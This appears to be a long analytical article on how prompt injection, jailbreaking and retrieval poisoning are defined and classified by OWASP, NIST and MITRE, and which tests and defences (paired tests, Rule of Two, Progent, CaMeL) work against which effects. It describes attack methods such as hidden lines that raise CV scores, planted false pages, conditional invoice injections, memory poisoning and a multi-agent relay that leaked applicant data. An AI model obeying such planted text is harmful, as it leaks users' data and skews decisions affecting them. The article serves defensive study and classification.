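Germain's hot dog article is a clear example of case (d), the planted page with a false claim and no instruction. Writers have several names for this kind of attack. Underhill (2026) uses "GEO poisoning" in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* for attacks that change AI answers through public web content. Schneier titled his post "Poisoning AI Training Data", which is misleading because search tools found the article on the web and nobody had to train a model on it.

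*TRIS* (2026) distinguishes classical poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data, from poisoning at the retrieval stage, which requires only a way to add to the documents a system searches. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also separates passages that contain wrong answers, which it calls knowledge poisoning, from passages that contain instructions, which it calls indirect prompt injection. Zou and colleagues likewise contrast their "malicious knowledge" with injected instructions.

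That distinction suggests that a text is an injection only if it contains an instruction that the model follows, which rules out case (d). The instruction must also be one that the user's task didn't authorise the agent to follow. The oven temperature in a recipe, for example, isn't an injection if the user asked the agent to follow the recipe. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about a document containing a request to send a finished report to a certain address. The request is just content if the user wanted a summary, but it is a valid instruction if the user told the agent to do what the document says.

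The test also leaves out attacks that most people would call injections but that don't have to be phrased as instructions. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the attack text is forged reasoning that concludes a request is allowed, and it works because the model treats the text as its own. JudgeDeceiver uses optimised strings that may mean nothing to a human reader.

The alternative is to define an injection by behaviour, as any text that makes the application do something its developer or user didn't intend. This covers forged reasoning and optimised strings. It also covers (d) if the developer wanted correct answers, but not if the developer wanted answers based on the retrieved documents, since the system then worked as intended.

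On the first reading, the behaviour test is far too broad, because it would count nearly every error from a bad source as an injection. An encyclopedia's honest mistake, an outdated price list or a joke on a forum would all qualify whenever a chatbot repeated them.

It seems better to ask how the model uses the text. Developers of RAG systems want the model to treat retrieved passages as evidence about the user's question. In (d) the model does this, but the evidence is false. In an injection, the text affects the model in some other way, such as by giving an order, imitating a more trusted role or triggering a quirk of the model. By this test, (d) is not a prompt injection. It is data poisoning if someone planted the page to corrupt what a system retrieves, as Germain did, and ordinary deception if someone wrote the page to fool human readers and a chatbot happened to find it.

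Some cases are hard to classify. The Guardian's hidden text without instructions probably counts as poisoning, since ChatGPT used it as evidence about the camera, although visitors couldn't see it to check it. The question at the start of a PoisonedRAG passage is there to get the passage retrieved, like the keywords in search spam, and contains no instruction to the model. The hardest case is a statement about the other sources, such as the claim in Nestaas and colleagues' footnote that one page was the only reliable source about their lab. It is phrased as a fact but works as an instruction to ignore the other documents.

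An instruction planted in a company's document store is both poisoning and injection, because "poisoning" refers to where the attacker puts the text and "injection" refers to how the text works. Zhang and colleagues include planted instructions among their 13 poisoning attacks. OWASP has had separate entries for prompt injection, poisoning and weaknesses in embeddings.

The label matters because a filter that looks for instructions will find none in (d). As *RAGSentinel* points out, planted passages are designed to look relevant, fluent and plausible, so a defence that judges only the text relies on something the attacker controls.

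### How the effect lasts

A planted passage stays in the document store, and the system can retrieve it for anyone who asks a matching question. The effect of an injection typed into a chat usually ends with the conversation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same persistence in poisoned files, graphs of linked facts, and agents' memories.

Correcting the original page may not correct the answer, because a RAG system usually searches its own copy of each passage. The false version remains until the developer updates that copy. A targeted passage affects so few questions that the developer may have no reason to look for it.

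An assistant's memory can also carry the effect into later sessions, as in Greshake and colleagues' pirate example and the "summarise" buttons Microsoft found.

The delay makes the attack harder to stop. Chang and colleagues discuss defences that track where each piece of text came from and limit what untrusted text can do. Such a defence can stop a hostile email from triggering a payment immediately, but it can't stop a later payment triggered by a rule that the assistant saved from the email and now treats as trusted. Preventing this requires controls on what the assistant may save to memory and how it may use that memory later.

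An attacker can also make an instruction conditional. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, an invoice contains an instruction for the agent to send the invoice to an outsider, but only if the user asks to pay it. Someone who tests the agent only by asking for a summary would see nothing happen and conclude that the invoice was harmless.

Some agents keep a memory of past problems and their solutions, and look up similar ones when they face a new task. Zhang and colleagues found these agents highly vulnerable. An attacker who adds a false solution to the memory can lead the agent to call a particular tool. Methods like PoisonedRAG need few changes to work here because the agent also searches its memory by similarity.

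Memory can turn case (d) into an injection. Suppose a page falsely calls a website the most reliable source on a subject. While the assistant is answering one question, that claim is only bad evidence. If the assistant saves it as a rule to prefer that website, the claim becomes an instruction it follows in later conversations.

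## How do OWASP, NIST and MITRE classify these attacks?

OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. NIST has treated the two as overlapping categories since 2025, and MITRE lists them as separate techniques. To some degree, all three define their categories by both method and effect, so one attack can belong to several categories.

### Who publishes these schemes, and what force do they have?

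OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP (2024) offered the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications "for general informational purposes only", and the list is not a law or regulation.

Auditors and corporate buyers nevertheless treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, according to a guide by Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents. Respan labels the flaws it finds with OWASP and ATLAS identifiers, so a developer may first see these categories in a test report or a customer's questionnaire.

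NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency. Following its AI guidance is generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. It maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, and CWE, a dictionary of weaknesses in software and hardware. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its guidance on prompt injection is not binding.

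### How OWASP's wording changed

OWASP's first drafts date from mid-2023. In version 0.5, OWASP (2023) described a direct injection as an attacker influencing the model's input, and an indirect one as the effect of a "poisoned" data source. By version 0.9, OWASP (2023) had added that direct injection was also known as "jailbreaking" and occurred when a malicious user overwrote or revealed the system prompt. OWASP (2023) kept both statements in version 1.1, published in October 2023.

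This definition gives some strange results. In case (a), where a user talks a bare model into producing forbidden content, the attack isn't a jailbreak because there is no system prompt to overwrite or reveal. But making a translation app write a pirate poem is a jailbreak, because the user has overwritten the developer's instructions.

OWASP's 2023 text covered skewed outputs better, warning that an injection could influence "critical decision-making processes under the guise of normal operation". One of its examples was a résumé with hidden instructions that made a model call the candidate excellent. OWASP classed this as an indirect injection because a member of the employer's staff, not the applicant, was using the model.

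OWASP published the next edition, which it calls the 2025 list, in November 2024. Its entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* now defined jailbreaking as "a form of prompt injection" in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. The definition no longer required a system prompt, so case (a) now counted as a jailbreak. It also let the attacker supply the input by any route, so case (e), where hidden text on a web page makes an assistant produce forbidden content, counted too.

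The word "entirely" is too strong, though. If a role-play prompt gets one forbidden recipe out of a model that still refuses every other forbidden request, most people would call that a successful jailbreak, even though the model hasn't entirely abandoned its safety rules.

OWASP also wrote that developers can reduce injection through the system prompt and input handling, while preventing jailbreaks requires continued updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. These different remedies are a good practical reason to keep the terms separate, even if one attack is a form of the other.

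The 2025 edition also made clear that an injection doesn't need an attacker. In one scenario, a company puts an instruction in a job advert to expose applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction uses a model to improve their résumé and triggers the detection. The chatbot that answered as a gerbil after reading Willison's release notes would also count as an unintentional injection.

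OWASP's current edition is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to Respan, it defines an injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. An injection is direct if the input comes from the user or someone with the user's access path, and indirect if the model takes it in from outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw. Jailbreaking is now a subset of direct injection in which the attacker tries to make the model violate its safety protocols.

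The claim that OWASP narrowed the term rests on Respan's paraphrase, and Coker's article on the new list doesn't mention it. If Respan is right, the three editions treat the two disputed cases as follows:

| OWASP edition | What is jailbreaking? | Is (a) a jailbreak? | Is (e) a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Another name for direct injection | No | No |
| 2025 | A form of injection | Yes | Yes |
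| 2026, according to Respan | A subset of direct injection | Yes | No |

On the 2026 reading, (e) is an indirect injection that happens to produce forbidden content. A company that counted jailbreaks by OWASP's definition would leave out (e), even though the model's output may be word for word the same as in (a). It would also leave out Greshake and colleagues' jailbreak of Bing Chat through injected text. The 2025 wording handled such attacks better.

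The "summarise with AI" buttons that Microsoft found are also hard to classify as direct or indirect injection. The prompt arrives through the user's own access to the AI, which suggests direct injection, but a company wrote it and the user may never have read it.

### Which entries cover the same attacks?

Most entries changed position in 2026, so an identifier without a year can mislead. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in the 2025 list, but it is now Unbounded Consumption, which covers runaway computing and its costs. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide from a security training firm, gives an order and titles that the firm checked against OWASP's source repository. Six of the ten entries cover much of the same ground as the attacks in earlier sections:

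| 2026 entry | What it covers | An attack that fits |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input that changes a model's behaviour against the developer's intent | A hidden line in a CV |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Private data reaching a channel that nobody authorised | EchoLeak |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Corrupted data at any stage from training to retrieval | A false passage in a company's document store |
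| LLM07 Misinformation | Wrong or misleading output that is credible enough to affect a decision | A chatbot repeating Germain's hot dog ranking |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Extraction of system prompts and other text that users aren't meant to see | The Remoteli.io bot reciting its instructions |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects what a model reads | A passage built to match one question |

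LLM01, LLM05 and LLM09 mostly describe ways of attacking a system, while LLM02, LLM07 and LLM08 describe what goes wrong, so a successful attack fits more than one entry. EchoLeak was an injection (LLM01) that leaked data (LLM02). It also fits LLM10, Improper Output Handling, which since 2026 has explicitly covered programs that automatically fetch images named in a model's answer.

A PoisonedRAG passage also falls under three OWASP categories. The copy of the user's question at the start exploits the similarity search (LLM09), the false statement after it corrupts the document store (LLM05), and the resulting answer is misinformation (LLM07).

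The wider scope of LLM05 now clearly covers case (d), the planted page with a false claim and no instruction. OWASP's 2023 poisoning entry was about training data. One of its examples was a competitor brand planting inaccurate documents, but these targeted a model's training or embeddings. The 2025 edition described an attacker changing a document in a RAG system, but it listed this under prompt injection, and the document contained malicious instructions. Respan and HackerDNA both report that the 2026 poisoning entry extends to retrieval.

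LLM09 doesn't seem to be a better fit for (d), although Respan notes that many attacks on embeddings work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. LLM09's examples are mostly about secrecy, such as reconstructing a text from its embedding or retrieving another customer's documents from a shared store. A false page that ranks well simply because it is relevant doesn't exploit any flaw of that kind.

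LLM07 covers both a model's own mistakes and answers skewed by an attacker, provided they are credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. It could therefore include a candidate's score that a hidden line of text raised from 6 to 8. However, OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection already listed biased outputs and manipulated decisions among the results of an injection. Neither skewed scores or rankings nor forbidden content has a separate entry.

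LLM08 replaced an entry called System Prompt Leakage and now also covers leaks of retrieved policy text and the descriptions of an application's tools. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a company that sells security testing, reports that OWASP rates the severity of such a leak from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker could do with the text.

OWASP classifies unwanted actions under LLM03, Excessive Agency, which covers models with more functions, permissions or freedom than their job requires. The category applies whatever caused the action, so it can include a payment triggered by injected text or one made by honest mistake. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covering models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. The LLM list is for models that are components of an application. An assistant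 that forwards emails is a borderline case, and OWASP advises developers to read both lists.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 entries

A group of nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors, proposed 43 threats for OWASP's first list and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at that time.

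For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared the vote with incident records. It gathered 7,714 from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. OWASP could classify 6,639 of them, and the other 14% or so lacked enough detail. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want a single year of imperfect data to overturn the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

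The rankings by practitioner vote and by incident count differed most for two entries. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked entries by incident count alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident count, and ended up seventh.

OWASP can't simply have averaged the two ranks. Injection came eleventh or lower by incidents, so even in the best case its average would have been:

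> 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive Information Disclosure came second in the final list, and Invicti describes it as the one entry on which the vote and the incident data fully matched. If it ranked second in both, its average rank would be 2, ahead of injection's. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of ranks, and injection must have had a large lead in the vote.

The top position is therefore good evidence of what security practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure frequency or damage. People whose job is to stop attackers may give less thought to errors a model makes without an attacker, which would explain the low vote for misinformation. Some also have a commercial interest, since the project's sponsors include companies that sell AI security (OWASP, 2026).

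### Does a "defence effect" explain the missing incidents?

OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The project's leaders call this a defence effect. Invicti goes further and says that low incident counts mean the defences are working.

Defence probably accounts for some of the gap, but the published figures don't show how much. Years of effort against an attack don't necessarily remove it from vulnerability databases. Web developers have fought SQL injection for more than two decades and have a clean fix, yet it still came third in MITRE's 2024 ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses, which draws on public vulnerability records.

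The explanation is also hard to reconcile with other statements from the same project. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. HackerDNA reports that OWASP acknowledges in its own guidance that no reliable way to prevent injection exists. If so, the defences can't be keeping the count low by stopping nearly every injection at the model. More plausibly, careful companies keep it low by limiting what a model can reach, so that an injection succeeds but does nothing worth reporting.

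Many successful injections may also go unnoticed. In its 2023 drafts, OWASP wrote that the manipulation "often goes undetected" (version 0.5) and warned that users might trust the manipulated response (version 0.9). The problem is worst for skewed outputs, because an employer who sees only a plausible score or a shopper who gets a biased recommendation has nothing to report.

Some incidents filed under Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency, the two entries for which the incident record most clearly supported the vote, may have begun as injections. If an injection makes an assistant leak a customer list, a classifier that has to choose one category could reasonably choose Sensitive Information Disclosure. If it makes an agent delete files, Excessive Agency fits well, since that entry applies whatever the cause. This would matter less if OWASP allowed several labels per incident,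 but Invicti and ReversingLabs report only that it sorted them.

The choice of databases could have a similar effect. A vulnerability database records flaws in particular products, and vendors don't always accept that an injection is one, as PromptArmor found with Writer. Hidden text on a shop's website isn't a flaw in any product. But journalists can easily notice a chatbot's false statement, and it is easy to record in a database of AI harms, which would favour misinformation.

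Advait Patel, an engineer who created another OWASP tool, suggested to ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners are worried about, while the incident data shows what has caused harm. On that view, not every gap between them needs a special explanation. But Patel, too, accepts the defence effect for injection.

Another possible explanation is that successful attacks are uncommon. Google and Khodayari et al. found few attempted thefts on public web pages, which fits this explanation but is little evidence about targeted attacks.

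OWASP's reasoning has a weakness here, because it takes a low count as a sign that the public record understates the risk, while a high count would surely have supported the same first place. The idea that defences keep the count low could be tested by labelling each incident separately by cause and result, then comparing organisations with strong and weak protection. If defences explain the low count, injections should be much more common among the poorly protected organisations. If the missing injections turn up under leaks and unwanted actions, the way incidents are filed is the better explanation. Both checks would miss skewed scores that nobody noticed.

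### NIST: attacks sorted by goal

NIST's main scheme for classifying attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2). It covers attacks on machine learning in general, from image classifiers to chatbots, and sorts them largely by the attacker's goal and what the attacker can control.

The first edition of NIST's report is dated 2023 but came out in January 2024. It divided prompt injection into direct and indirect kinds and treated jailbreaking as part of the direct kind. On his blog that month, Willison welcomed the attention to prompt injection but objected that NIST had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of it.

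The March 2025 edition comes much closer to Willison's view. It introduces a broader category, direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. A prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to a prompt written by someone with more authority, such as the developer.

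Case (a) is therefore a jailbreak and not an injection, because a bare model has no developer's prompt. A user who tells the grandmother story to a delivery company's support bot can be doing both. NIST counts only direct attacks as jailbreaks, so case (e) falls outside its definition. According to Respan, case (e) also falls outside the definition in OWASP's 2026 list, apparently for a different reason.

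NIST classifies the other effects of an indirect injection more neatly than OWASP does, by whether the attacker harms a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. Leaking the email in case (b) is a privacy attack, and raising the score in case (c) is an integrity attack, although both begin with the same kind of hidden text. A fourth attacker goal, enabling misuse, covers jailbreaks, which get past restrictions on harmful output.

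NIST's treatment of (d) is less convincing. It discusses the poisoning of a RAG system's documents, including PoisonedRAG, under indirect prompt injection. That makes sense if the category means any attack through material the model reads, but it fits badly with NIST's own emphasis on trusted and untrusted text, because a false passage can change an answer even when the model uses its sources exactly as the developer instructed.

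OWASP's 2025 entry on injection listed NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* as a reference, and that document has NIST's most careful distinction between injection and jailbreaking. The 2026 edition has an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine outside frameworks, but Invicti's list of the nine doesn't include *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The two NIST documents in the appendix are the AI Risk Management Framework and its companion on generative AI, AI 600-1. Both help organisations manage risks, but the mapping won't lead readers to the distinction.

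### MITRE: attacks recorded step by step

ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Both group techniques (what an attacker does) under tactics (why the attacker does it at that stage of the attack).

In MITRE ATLAS, prompt injection is technique AML.T0051, with sub-techniques for direct (AML.T0051.000) and indirect (AML.T0051.001) injection. Jailbreaking is a separate technique, AML.T0054. OWASP's 2025 entry refers to both sub-techniques and to AML.T0054, but it calls the latter "LLM Jailbreak Injection: Direct" instead of "LLM Jailbreak", the name ATLAS uses. The changed name fits OWASP's classification of jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but obscures the fact that ATLAS lists them as separate techniques.

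ATLAS has listed injection under execution, the tactic of getting a system to run something for the attacker, and jailbreaking under privilege escalation and defence evasion. This classification resembles the first two stages of Brodt and colleagues' kill chain.

The separation isn't complete, because ATLAS originally described a jailbreak as the result of a carefully crafted prompt injection, which is why Pillar Security could cite it to support the view that jailbreaking is a subset of prompt injection. But a model can end up answering without its restrictions even if no one uses a prompt to remove them. Someone can get the same result by fine-tuning away the model's refusals. An analyst can record such a case under ATLAS's separate number for jailbreaks, but it doesn't fit OWASP's definition of a jailbreak as a type of prompt injection.

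An analyst can also assign several techniques to one attack, so (e) can have both numbers. ATLAS has other techniques for poisoning a RAG system and for leaking data through a model. Using several labels suits a report on a particular intrusion, which has to record the attacker's steps in order. It is less useful for comparing how often attacks happen, since a long attack gets more labels than a short one.

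MITRE's other catalogue, CWE, classifies flaws in products rather than attacks. CWE-1427 is the improper neutralisation of input used for LLM prompting. It applies when a product builds a prompt from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that data from the developer's directions. This definition resembles Willison's test about joined text. It covers the applications in (b), (c) and (e), but not the bare model in (a), where no application has built a prompt.

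David C's December 2025 article for the NCSC explains the underlying flaw rather than cataloguing attacks. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". OWASP had used a similar term in its 2023 list, warning that an indirect injection would make a model act as a "confused deputy". It later dropped the phrase, and the same passage in *LLM01*, a web version of the 2023 entry, says only that steering of the model's output becomes "less stable". The older wording was clearer about who gains power over whom. It describes (b) well, because the attacker uses the assistant's access to email, but it fits (a) poorly, because the user doesn't use anyone else's authority.

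### The five cases in each scheme

The table uses OWASP's 2026 list as Respan describes it, NIST's 2025 edition and MITRE's ATLAS techniques. Labels marked "method" describe how an attack works, and those marked "effect" describe what it achieves or is meant to achieve. Where OWASP has two labels, an analyst could reasonably choose either or both.

| Case | OWASP | NIST | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
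| (a) A role-play gets forbidden content from a bare model | LLM01, direct injection, jailbreak subset (both) | Direct prompting attack (method); jailbreak (both) | AML.T0054 (effect); also AML.T0051.000 on the original wording (method) |
| (b) Hidden text makes an assistant send out a private email | LLM01, indirect injection (method); LLM02 (effect) | Indirect injection (method); privacy (effect) | AML.T0051.001 (method); data leakage (effect) |
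| (c) A hidden line raises an application's score | LLM01, indirect injection (method); LLM07 (effect) | Indirect injection (method); integrity (effect) | AML.T0051.001 (method) |
| (d) A planted page contains a false claim but no instruction | LLM05 (method); LLM07 (effect) | Poisoning, discussed under indirect injection (method); integrity (effect) | RAG poisoning (method) |
| (e) Hidden text makes an assistant produce forbidden content | LLM01, indirect injection, not a jailbreak (method) | Indirect injection, not a jailbreak (method) | AML.T0051.001 (method); AML.T0054 (effect) |

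## Which tests and defences work against which effect?

Safety training and output filters work best against jailbreaks, while limits on an application's data and tools work best against leaks and unwanted actions. Neither does much to prevent skewed scores, rankings or answers. Skewed outputs are also the hardest to detect, because they look like any other output.

### What the output shows

A reviewer or a filter can recognise a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent as forbidden without knowing which prompt produced them. Leaks and unwanted actions tend to show up in an application's logs, for example as a payment to an unknown account or a request to a strange web address. A reviewer reading the logs also has to know what the user asked for, since the user may have wanted that payment.

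A reviewer can learn almost nothing from a score of 8 out of 10 without a second score to compare it with.

### The paired test

In a paired test, you run the same task with and without the suspect text and keep everything else the same. A model's output varies from run to run, so each version needs several runs. If the results of the two versions differ by clearly more than that variation, the suspect text probably had an effect.

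Suppose an employer suspects a hidden line in a CV and has its AI judge score the CV ten times with the line and ten times without it. These figures are invented:

| Score | Runs without the line | Runs with the line |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 6.4 | 7.4 |

The shift is one point. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary, is about 0.52 in each column. The standard error of the shift, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is therefore:

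> √(0.52² ÷ 10 + 0.52² ÷ 10) ≈ 0.23

The shift is more than four times the standard error, and chance rarely produces one more than twice the standard error. If the employer interviews everyone who scores an 8, the line raises the applicant's chance of an interview from roughly zero to about 40%. An employer who ran each version only once would have had a 24% chance of getting a 7 both times and seeing no effect.

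For a ranking or a recommendation, you can count how often the product comes first instead of averaging scores. It is also important to shuffle the other pages between runs, since Kumar and Lakkaraju's experiment with coffee machines showed how much input order matters.

Retrieved documents need two versions of the test. The first replaces the suspect page with a neutral one and keeps the other pages fixed, which measures the page's effect on the model. The second deletes the page and runs the search again, which also measures the effect of its having displaced another source.

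The test shows whether the removed text influenced the score, but not whether it was dishonest, since deleting an honest line about a degree would lower a score too. It also requires knowing which text to remove. To find hidden text, a program can compare the text stored in a file with the text it reads from an image of the page, and treat anything missing from the image as suspect. There is no similar shortcut for finding visible false claims or flattering prose.

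Testing everyone also creates false alarms. An employer that tested 1,000 honest CVs and flagged every shift of more than two standard errors would flag about 50 by chance.

MELON, a defence for agents, makes the opposite comparison by keeping the suspect text and masking the user's task. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, the text probably caused them. This method suits detecting unwanted actions, but Chang and colleagues point out that a conditional injection may stay inactive during the masked run, because masking the user's request can also remove the trigger.

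### What a single success rate hides

Chang and colleagues argue that developers test prompt injection as if it were one kind of attack. Their taxonomy, from November 2026, describes each injection along nine dimensions with two categories each:

| Dimension | First category | Second category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system doesn't trust it | The system trusts it |
| Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack | Several texts combine to form it |
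| Visibility | The user can see the text | The text is hidden |
| Interpretability | A person can read it directly | It needs decoding or translating |
| Condition | None | It acts only if a condition holds |
| Agent's stored state | Unchanged | Changed, for example through a saved memory |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of an action or answer |
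| User's task | Disrupted | Preserved |

The last two dimensions most affect whether anyone notices an injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to their supervisor. If an injection makes the agent send it only to the attacker, the task fails, and the supervisor may ask where the report is. If the agent sends it to both the supervisor and the attacker, the task still succeeds. A test that checks only whether the supervisor received the report would record a success and miss the leak.

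The user may not notice that a task has been "disrupted". In another of the paper's examples, the user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice, and an injection makes the agent report a total of $50. The agent takes no extra action and the summary looks complete, but the task counts as disrupted because the total is wrong. A score raised by a hidden line belongs in the same category.

An attack that changes only content and leaves the task intact can pass checks on both actions and results. For example, a correct answer could also contain an image URL that carries private data, much as in EchoLeak.

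Chang and colleagues then examined nine sets of test attacks. One set, LLMail-Inject, contains 208,095 different attacks but only four scenarios. Of the 144 possible pairings of categories from different dimensions, 19 appeared in none of the nine sets.

To see whether such gaps matter, they ran GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, on 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, each with an injection. No attack succeeded, even without a defence. They then had a model rewrite the injections so that each one was conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at content. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded (17.5%).

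Eight attacks succeeded against MELON. Three got past a small classifier trained to spot injections, and three got past PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions. The agent completed 90% of its users' tasks with PromptArmor but only 40% with the classifier, a difference that the attack success rate doesn't measure.

With only 40 cases, a difference of one or two attacks means little, so MELON probably didn't make things worse. The researchers had also chosen the model partly because it did so well on the original attacks. Even so, the rise from zero to seven successful attacks is hard to attribute to chance, and it shows that a 0% success rate may apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

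### Safety training and output filters

If safety training fails to make a model refuse, a filter on the output, often called a classifier, can still catch the jailbreak.

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its classifiers block more requests about biology and cybersecurity than those of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. It also says that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests, because the company chose a wide safety margin while it works on their accuracy.

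These defences help with an injection only if the injected task is forbidden, and forwarding a sales report or giving a product a favourable review is not.

### Ranking instructions and detecting injections

Training a model to prioritise instructions by their source addresses injections more directly. It helps against a hidden instruction to praise a product, but not against a planted page that only states a falsehood, because that page contains no instruction for the model to disregard.

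Developers now automate part of this training. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model trained to attack OpenAI's other models so that their weaknesses could be fixed before release. One reason, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), was that its latest models already scored so high on the commonly used robustness tests that those tests could no longer show much improvement.

Detectors such as PromptArmor look for the attack in the incoming text, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until the detector misses it. Willison reported on an October 2025 study in which most of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections failed once attackers adapted to them.

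Detectors and training can reduce the number of successful attacks, but a company shouldn't give an agent dangerous powers on the assumption that these defences will always work.

### Limits on data and actions

The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can do. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published on 31 October 2025, is a simple version. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

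- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised by a person or some other reliable check. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft, to actions such as deleting files.

Willison liked the rule but soon noticed that Meta's diagram labelled any combination of two properties "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without the second property, access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that this property also covers every system that matters to the user, so an agent without it could act only somewhere harmless, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

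The rule doesn't stop injected text from skewing answers. A shopping assistant that reads sellers' pages but has no access to private data and can't buy anything has only one of the three properties, so it easily meets the rule. A hidden line on a seller's page can still make it recommend the wrong coffee machine.

OpenAI's browsing agent has a similar limit, a "logged out mode" in which it works without the user's credentials. An injection then can't make the agent use the user's accounts, but the agent still reads the same web pages.

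Other systems check each tool call as the agent makes it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one called Progent, which compares every call with a list of permissions. On a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Because Progent uses a language model to update its permissions, the researchers also wrote an attack that presented the malicious action as routine and already approved. That attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

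The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tried only one such attack, and the disguise may have made it less persuasive to the agent itself. They also work for a company that builds security tools on this principle. With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and others proposed in 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's, and works in three steps:

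1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program listing the steps to take.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts or summarises what the program needs. The privileged model never sees the result.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and, before every tool call, checks whether the developer's rules allow that data to go there.

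An injection in an email may alter the quarantined model's output, but only the privileged model can send anything, and it never reads the email.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its stated scope succeeded. CaMeL's developers also showed that some information can leak indirectly, for instance through whether the program stops with an error.

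The protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without its optional rules on where data may go. The user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database that contained an injection. A second agent put the summary into a written request to the third, whose job was to send messages.

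The third agent treated that whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model therefore treated the injection as an instruction, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent had followed its own plan correctly, but the injected text was given more authority as it passed between them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this flaw by having agents send instructions and data to each other separately. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran its own copy of it, and 0.0% with the fix. Separate copies of CaMeL therefore stopped nearly all the attacks in that test despite the flaw.

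### Why a secure agent can still give a biased answer

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with CaMeL, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant runs a program that reads the calendar, has a model format the entries and emails the result to John. An injection in a calendar invitation can't add a recipient or make the assistant open other files, because the program is already fixed. But it can change what the email says, so John may receive a false schedule.

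The same applies to a summary. The user wants the quarantined model's text, and the software is right to deliver it. Checking where the text came from and where it is going doesn't show whether the summary is fair. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude from its goals attacks that affect only text, such as a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary.

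A skewed output can even trigger an action that the plan allows. An employer's program might contain these two steps:

> score = the quarantined model's rating of the CV
>
> if score is 8 or more, send an interview invitation

A hidden line in the CV raises the score from 6 to 8, and the software sends the invitation. Peters-Gill and colleagues confirm that untrusted data in CaMeL can affect which planned branches the program takes, though it can't add new ones.

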